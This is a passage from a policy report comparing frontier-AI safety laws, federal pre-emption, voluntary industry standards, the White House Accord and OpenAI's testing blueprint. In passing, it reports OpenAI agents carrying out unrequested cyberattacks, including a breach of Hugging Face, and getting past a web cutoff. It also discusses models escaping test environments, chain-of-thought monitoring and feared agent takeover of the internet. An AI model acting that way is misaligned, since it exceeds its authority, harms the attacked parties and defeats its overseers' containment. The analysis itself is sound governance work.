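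| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

### One developer under four laws

Suppose an American company that had $600 million in revenue last year trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to sell access to the model in Europe and in all three states.

The model is at three times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Because the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there before it places the model on the market, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. It has the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and extra duties on evaluation, risk, incidents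 and security. If it has signed the Code, it sends the AI Office its risk report before launch. A serious breach could cost it 3% of its revenue ($18 million) or €15 million, whichever is worth more at the time.

In the three states, the company has none of the duties described above, such as publishing a framework, reporting incidents to the states or, in Illinois, hiring an auditor. Its model used only 30% of the computing power that makes a frontier model, and the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. No state official can add the model to the list, however dangerous it turns out to be. The result would change only if the company put more than another 7 × 10^25 FLOP into the same model, for example through reinforcement learning.

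Suppose the company trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With $600 million in revenue, it would be a large frontier developer in all three states and would take on the full set of duties as each law came into force. With $400 million, it would be an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to produce the short model report and the incident reports, but it would not need a framework or an audit and would not face the main fines. In Europe, its revenue would affect only the size of a possible fine.

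Under state law, two companies with equally capable models can have very different duties because one earns more or used more computing power. These laws depend heavily on whether compute thresholds still cover the right models, because no state regulator can correct the mistake if they don't.

### Who has to hire an auditor

Compulsory audits have been the hardest provision to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York legislators removed an outside assessment requirement from their original bill after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Both states now require large developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and developers can lawfully report that they used none. The text of the EU's AI Act does not require third-party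 evaluation either, although the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

Illinois was the first state to require annual third-party audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

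An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure by publishing a framework, following it and reporting what the law requires. The same section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably examine whether the company's safety claims are true. But no part of the act requires an assessment of whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak one should pass. The act gives access to a redacted version of the report to state officials, who may therefore see less than the auditor did.

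### Whether anyone can stop a release

None of the three state laws lets an agency delay, refuse or reverse a model's release. A developer can publish its risk assessment when it releases the model. Even if the assessment describes a serious danger, the company has complied as long as its own framework allows the release. If the framework forbids the release, the company can be fined, but the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

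In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works more like a register than a licence, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety unless officials ask for more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

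The EU has the strongest power of the four. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can face the same fines as one that breaks the Act itself, up to $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

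Even so, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model in Europe, as it would under a licensing system, and the Commission has to find a reason to act. Restricting a model after release works reasonably well when the company runs it on its own servers, but it would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

American lawmakers have considered stronger powers and dropped them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. On 12 June 2026, however, the federal government used export controls under trade law, rather than any frontier AI law, to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who are not US citizens.

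### The federal government and pre-emption

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. The main dispute in Washington is about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

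The White House's *National Policy Framework*, its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and would still decide where data centres go and how they use AI themselves. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This restriction would cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do. The White House also asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, so the state duties could disappear without a federal regulator to take them over.

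On 2 June 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a more detailed proposal as a discussion draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) borrows much from the states, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue line for large developers. It adds a lower line of $50 million, below which a company would not be a frontier developer. The draft would also write CAISI into law and give it duties that include testing models, developing voluntary standards and analysing audit reports. One section is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development".

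The draft's definitions go further than any state law on two points. First, theft of a frontier model's weights or a failure of its safeguards would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Second, licensed auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate as well as whether the developer obeys the law.

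The standard for "adequate" safeguards is a weak point. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An auditor would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. There is no agreed method for doing so, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Illinois audit requires an easier judgment, and its results are likely to be more consistent.

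Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common regulatory model, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The texts mostly support the first view. The thresholds are identical, and a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The substantive differences are the Illinois audit and whatever rules New York's new office adopts. These similarities weaken the argument that state laws on frontier models already impose fifty sets of rules, but not the worry that later states will add their own.

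OpenAI's position falls between the White House's and the states'. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praises the three states for creating a de facto national standard and wants Congress to build on it, but warns against "policy creep" and against states making national security decisions. CSIS, a think tank, views the states' role similarly but worries less about fragmentation. It notes that the heaviest state proposals failed and the modest ones became law, which is useful for Congress to know.

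The states have partly prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois can do the same for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. Much of the dispute over pre-emption is therefore about what would replace the state laws. A federal law with licensed auditors could put developers in California and New York under closer scrutiny than they face now, while one that only removed the states' power would end most of the binding duties that American frontier developers have at home.

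## The case for voluntary standards shared among developers

Congress has argued for more than a year over who should write the rules for frontier models, and the first mandatory state audits do not begin until 2028. Some developers and the Trump administration want the companies to agree on voluntary rules among themselves in the meantime. OpenAI would keep such rules even after Congress acts, arguing that laws alone cannot make the work inside a lab safe.

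### Why rivals might want a common rule

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, and they find out sooner. OpenAI, for example, monitors everything its Astra model does during a task, Lehane writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company also requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. A legislator could hardly have specified these measures in 2024, and a law that fixed them today might become outdated. Monitors that read written reasoning become less useful if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, already called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. Engineers from several companies could revise a shared standard in weeks.

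Developers can also adopt a practice quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By the middle of the month Sam Altman had called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). By the end of the month, six companies had signed a document calling for outside auditors. Illinois, by contrast, gave developers until January 2028 to start their audits.

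The argument about competition is the most important because it explains why the rule has to be shared. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A shared rule could relieve that pressure, but how easily depends on what a developer gains by breaking it. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend three extra months testing a model or to rush it out. The invented numbers below are one developer's payoffs.

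| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, when speed mostly wins customers | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, when an accident would hurt every developer | 2 | 1 |

If speed mostly wins customers, a developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if the rival tests, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival rushes. Both developers therefore rush and get 1, although each would get 3 if both tested. Promising to test does not help, because each still gains by breaking the promise. A penalty of 2 for rushing would help, because it would cut the payoffs from rushing to 2 and −1, making testing the better choice in both cases.

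If an accident at one company would make customers lose trust in all of them, a developer might gain less by rushing while its rival tests than by testing too. Each developer then wants to test as long as it expects the other to, and a believable public standard may be enough to create that expectation without any penalty. So the case for voluntary standards depends a good deal on whether developers fear each other's accidents more than they fear falling behind.

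There is some sign that frontier developers learn from one another about safety. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. He also thinks competition can improve safety. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice.

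This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in it, but it is plausible for practices that demand little of a company and appeal to researchers. It is less plausible as an explanation of why a rival would delay a launch. Amodei does not rely on example alone, and wants government help with the more demanding kinds of restraint.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent set of shared commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety frameworks, did not, and neither did any Chinese developer.

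The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should implement four layers of controls and audits, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in some detail. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table combines the layers with the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

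| Layer | What a company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; measures to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal review team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
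| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Directors who receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The layers are meant to catch each other's failures. If a model gets out of a company's sealed test environment, for example, the review team should notice that the seal does not work. If the team misses the problem or managers ignore it, the auditor can still find it and report it to directors who do not run the project. Banks use a similar arrangement, and it is sensible, but much of it is not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices and that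 the controls do not always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web.

Nobody enforces the accord. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Its use of "should" also leaves a company room to explain why it did something else. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord does not ask signatories to write the four layers into their own safety frameworks, but a signatory that did so could give it legal force in California, which can fine a large developer for breaking its framework.

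Reactions differed mainly over what should come next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The libertarian Cato Institute was fairly supportive of self-regulation that autumn. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading developers as a path towards an industry standard, though one that left questions open. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

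The December deadlines support Wheeler's objection in one respect. The minimum standards due in January are *internal*, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets. The argument about competition depends on a common rule, because a company with a strict standard still loses time to a rival with a loose one. Oddly, companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear whether the auditors will be independent and competent enough.

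The accord could still lead to a common rule. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. These meetings may matter more than the four layers, which describe how a company should organize its safety work but do not specify how safe a model has to be.

### Whether the accord's duties rise with capability

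The accord's commitments barely vary with capability. It separates companies that train and deploy frontier models from everyone else, and applies the same four layers of commitments to every company in the first group. These companies are expected to monitor capability, but that is its only role. If a signatory's next model could design a new pathogen and its current one could not, the company should have noticed, but none of the four layers would become stricter.

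This is defensible because the layers are a management structure, which a company with several capability thresholds needs at every one of them. An auditor could check whether a developer applied the safeguards its own framework requires at a given level, so the accord would use the tiers companies already have. But those tiers differ between companies, so two equally careful auditors examining equally capable models would check for different things. Oversight would rise with capability in the same way at all six companies only if they agreed on thresholds as well as committees.

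### Shared specifications and monitoring

Some of that more technical work has started at the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software projects, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open, modular specifications that turn broad international standards into criteria an assessor can check. The specifications will cover models, infrastructure and applications.

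Modules are useful because several companies often contribute to one product. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that a software firm built on a developer's model and runs in a third company's data centre. An assessor could check each company against the module for its part, and the hospital could combine the results instead of paying for a new assessment of the whole product. The developer could reuse its own result with the next customer. OpenAI also hopes a common technical language will help national institutions trust one another's work.

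Specifications of this kind tend to spread without a regulator, because customers ask for them and suppliers save money by meeting one set. That is an advantage over the accord. But customers mostly care about the product they are buying. A hospital has little reason to ask what a developer does with an unreleased model that only the developer's researchers use, and much of the worry about recursive self-improvement concerns such models.

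OpenAI's call for monitoring standards addresses that worry more directly. Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent place for frontier labs to start, especially monitoring for misalignment, because models now act more autonomously, use more powerful tools and work for longer. OpenAI is developing a framework for monitoring its models' activity, including internal use, and for reporting consequential incidents. It also wants companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems a model breaks into and materially accesses, alters or destroys during development or testing. Without that notice, a company might never learn who broke into its systems.

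Lehane proposes to build industry standards "with or without government support", but he offers them as a complement to mandatory federal rules. He describes the present arrangement, in which frontier labs largely set their own rules, as a fragmented system of private governance. So his company, which has done the most to promote voluntary standards in recent months, does not claim that they are enough.

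In a July essay, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested a body with more authority, led by the US and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The essay led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which in September were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers. Most brokerages that deal with the public have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI standards body that copied FINRA's private ownership but not its powers would lack most of what makes FINRA work.

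### Agreeing on when to slow down

A shared trigger for slowing would be the most valuable standard and the hardest to agree on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for restraint in early September. At about the same time, the company reported that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every one that its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). 杨 reported in *AI面临失控？*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal in the industry until common safety standards exist. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but it could not solve the problem alone and wanted formal safety bars that others would enforce.

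Amodei's more detailed plan starts by placing outside evaluators inside companies, because nobody could otherwise verify a promise to slow down. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training. He considers the plan urgent because he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

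For a trigger to work, companies have to agree on what to measure, what level counts, what each must then do, and when it may speed up again. Anthropic and OpenAI don't agree even on the level. Anthropic's top threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of research, and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up. Suppose that AI tripled the pace at both companies for several months. If each had promised to slow down at its own top threshold, Anthropic would have to slow down while OpenAI could carry on, so the more cautious company would lose its competitive position.

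The trigger would also be met inside a company, where rivals can't see it. A developer might be unsure whether it had crossed the line, as Anthropic's recent uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 suggests, and it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that it had not. This is why Amodei starts with evaluators, and why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools first. One of them, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government becomes involved. That seems right for the measurements, because developing them takes engineering more than legal authority. OpenAI says it has slowed or stopped work before when it could not make a system safe enough, but a company that does this alone gives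 its rivals no reason to do the same.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree on a slower pace might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits, while they weigh the benefits and harms of most technical standards. A shared test for whether a model can carry out a cyberattack looks like a technical standard, but an agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before June looks a lot like a limit on output.

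On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers claim the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. On this theory, customers lose out because the product they pay for improves more slowly than it otherwise would have.

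The claim looks weak if the subscribers have only public statements. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must put forward facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Several executives who separately conclude that AI is moving too fast have not conspired. The case would be stronger if they had then met and agreed on a date or a limit, which is roughly what a shared trigger would require.

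Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left any exception to Congress. A pact among AI companies to race less would be open to the same objection. The Court had also held in 1940, in a case against the oil company Socony-Vacuum, that officials' informal approval did not excuse companies that had fixed prices. The accord's signatories meet at the government's invitation, but they could not rely on that if they began to discuss release dates.

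The companies disagree about how much antitrust law matters here. Amodei, who describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging", asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. They may both be right, because much safety work involves no agreement to withhold or delay anything. Companies can publish their tests, warn one another about a newly discovered attack and adopt an Appia specification at fairly low legal risk, as long as they don't discuss prices or release plans.

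Antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could specify which topics companies can safely discuss, and the Justice Department already has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. An exemption would give companies more protection but could also shelter a cartel. Guidance is probably enough for standards on testing and monitoring, but it may not be enough for a joint limit on the pace of progress, since private plaintiffs can sue whatever the regulators think. Such a limit would relieve competitive pressure more than other forms of voluntary coordination, but it also has the greatest need for government authorization.

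### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with varied results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It grades the plants and tells chief executives how their peers did, but keeps the detailed findings from the public. Bad grades can raise a plant's insurance costs.

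In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in American nuclear safety after the accident. As his title suggests, utilities cooperated because another meltdown anywhere could have closed plants everywhere, so each had a strong interest in the worst operator's performance. This corresponds to the case in the table above in which an accident would hurt every developer.

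Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its criticism had little effect until 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

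The chemical industry's programme had no such backing during its first decade. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. In those years the association did not require outside verification or punish members who fell short.

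King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed member and non-member American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Then they examined which companies had joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

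The companies that joined already tended to be dirtier than their peers. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can enjoy a member's reputation without doing what membership requires. The study was not an experiment, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. But it compared companies in the same industry over the same years, which makes it much better evidence than the association's own reports of falling emissions.

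In two later papers, both from 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used plant-level data up to 2001 and found that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and frighten the neighbours of every other plant, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. The programme seems to have worked only where members already had a reason to care.

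Voluntary standards suit some frontier AI risks better than others. A model that escapes a test environment embarrasses its developer and draws political pressure onto the whole industry, so shared standards for containment and monitoring have a fair chance of working without much enforcement. Standards for delaying a release are less likely to work that way, because the company that waits puts itself at a disadvantage while everyone else benefits. AI developers also compete much harder than the utilities behind the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, most of which sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing each other their mistakes. No American agency can shut down an AI developer that ignores its peers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a nuclear plant.

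## The case for mandatory testing without a government veto

OpenAI wants Congress to make testing compulsory without giving the government the power to block a release. Its nine-page blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), explains how this would work. OpenAI justifies compulsory testing on democratic grounds, arguing that governments, "not private companies acting alone", should set the rules and that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances.

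The White House had just issued an executive order that relied on voluntary testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was pleased with the order but wanted President Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI.

### Seven duties in one federal law

OpenAI would build the federal law from the three state laws on frontier models. States would try out rules, Congress would adopt those the states converged on, and the federal law would then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". States would keep their powers over matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

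The federal law would impose at least seven duties. Khan (2026) wrote *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Khan finds that the most important duties depend on definitions, tests or institutions that do not yet exist. The table, which mostly follows Khan, lists each duty and what Congress would still have to settle.

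| Duty | What OpenAI proposes | What Congress would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation and safeguards | Developers test for cyber, weapons, loss-of-control and misalignment risks and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, add safeguards, and justify the remaining risk | What counts as a "severe" risk |
| Transparency | They publish a safety framework and reports, with redactions | What a report must contain, and who rules on disputed redactions |
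| Audit | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Who is qualified, and who chooses the auditor |
| Incident reporting | They report critical incidents involving deployed models, including unauthorized access to sensitive weights | What "critical" means, how fast to report, and to whom |
| Security | They protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | How strong the protection must be |
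| Whistleblowing | They do not retaliate against staff who report credible concerns | Which concerns qualify |
| Accountability | They face enforceable penalties and get no blanket immunity from liability | The size of the penalties and the standard of care |

Definitions like these can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Transparency is easier to start, because company frameworks and state laws offer templates. But a developer would write the framework, write the report and choose what to redact, and the yearly audit would check only whether the developer had followed the rules and its own framework. Khan would have developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

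Khan worries most that pre-emption would come before federal testing is ready. Congress can override state laws quickly, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors, and developers could spend that time under neither system. OpenAI partly guards against this by asking for pre-emption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", though a framework can become law long before anyone can run it. Congress could close most of the gap by copying the state duties on disclosure and incidents into federal law, since these need no new science, and by leaving each remaining state duty in force until its federal replacement works.

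Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would seriously consider a deal along these lines but doubts it would be enforced well. He thinks million-dollar fines are far too small for companies of this size and fears that a federal administration might ignore the law or apply it selectively. He also fears that Congress might never act again, in which case the states would have given up their power over all frontier risks in return for modest transparency.

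### How the release test would work

The tests would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but OpenAI does not say who would decide when it did. Before then, OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior official. CAISI would get flexible hiring rules like those of the federal programme that subsidizes chip factories. Security agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyber and weapons risks, and it would have access to classified computers.

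From then on, developers would have to submit "the most capable frontier models" for testing before public release. The law would also set thresholds for when a later version needs a new test. OpenAI leaves Congress to decide which models count as the most capable and what those thresholds should be.

CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how risky the resulting product is. It would then recommend mitigations. The developer would decide whether to adopt them and would have to publish the findings and its response. It could share the model with other outside testers before or during CAISI's review.

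OpenAI does not say how long CAISI would have to test a model, so suppose the law gave it 30 days. If CAISI's testers got past a model's biological filters and recommended stronger ones, the developer could lawfully spend a month improving the filters or release the model unchanged and publish its reasons. If three developers submitted models in the same week and CAISI had staff for only two tests, the third developer could release its model on day 31 "without penalty", and there would be no government findings to publish.

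The rule on missed deadlines is one of the weakest parts of the plan. As Khan points out, the test would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. A developer that expected bad results would have a reason to submit its model at a busy time. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extra two weeks, for example, would give CAISI a chance to finish and still protect companies from an open-ended wait.

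OpenAI does propose to penalize untested models in one way, by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that released its model because CAISI ran out of time might be unable to sell it to the government until CAISI or another recognized evaluator had tested it. But the rule as written requires only that an evaluation take place, so a model that did badly could still qualify for federal use.

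### Assessments between releases

A company could use a model internally for months to speed up its own research without having to submit it for a release test. OpenAI would therefore also require periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds, covering internal deployment, model security, monitoring, safeguards, and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

CAISI would work with developers, academics and security agencies to develop ways of measuring that progress. Developers would share their own measurements with CAISI. Private assessors certified by CAISI would check these measurements using its methods and report their findings to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether the country needed more safeguards. OpenAI does not ask for these findings to be public, although it does ask for this with the release test.

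There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's use of the term has shifted. In June the company said it saw "early signs" of it in current systems, because AI was already accelerating AI development. In September Lehane wrote that this acceleration was "not recursive self-improvement", only evidence of where things were heading. An assessor would therefore report that recursive self-improvement had begun under the June meaning but not under the September one.

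Khan considers the choice of measure the most durable source of leverage in the plan, because it determines what counts as dangerous. CAISI would formally write the standard, but with the companies' help and data. Khan accepts that some help is unavoidable, since much of the expertise is inside the labs, but asks for published methods, independent validation, and final authorship by the public body.

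Khan also questions why private firms should assess the developers. The federal government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for it to check directly. With roughly five frontier developers, government staff could do the work themselves, perhaps sooner than a new industry could form, and they would not depend on fees from the companies they assessed. This argument is strong while there are so few companies, but weaker if assessors have to examine many model versions and internal deployments. Khan thinks a mixed system would be reasonable in that case. Either way, CAISI would need the same scarce experts to run tests, write standards and measure self-improvement at the same time.

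### Why OpenAI would withhold a veto

A regulator with a veto and too few staff must either hold back models it has not examined or approve them without looking closely. This is a good reason for OpenAI's caution, and money may not solve the problem quickly. Khan reads the Obernolte–Trahan draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and the main limits at that level would be specialists' pay and the cost of classified computing facilities. But a lack of capacity is a reason to postpone a veto rather than to rule one out. OpenAI says CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, yet it presents the lack of a veto as part of CAISI's role rather than as a stage in its growth.

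Delay is another concern, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in avoiding it. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that Altman argued against government approval in Washington while OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock-market listing. Reuters notes that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models. Delay can also harm the public, for example if a new model would have helped hospitals find and fix flaws in their software.

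Still, a time limit addresses delay whether or not the regulator has a veto. American merger law sets a time limit without giving the regulator a veto. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. If the government objects, it has to persuade a court to stop the merger. Congress could write a similar rule for frontier models.

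OpenAI's argument about gradual release supports its conclusion better. In what the company calls iterative deployment, a developer releases a model, sees how people use it, fixes problems and releases an improved version. If every version needed permission, developers might combine their changes into a few large releases, each a bigger jump for testers and users. But this approach works only for mistakes that a developer can still correct, and developers often can't correct a model that people have already downloaded.

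OpenAI also wants to avoid "a single institutional gatekeeper". In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, finds the plan reasonable because a civilian agency testing in mostly unclassified ways would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. The plan may not fully achieve this, because CAISI would also rely on classified computers and data from security agencies.

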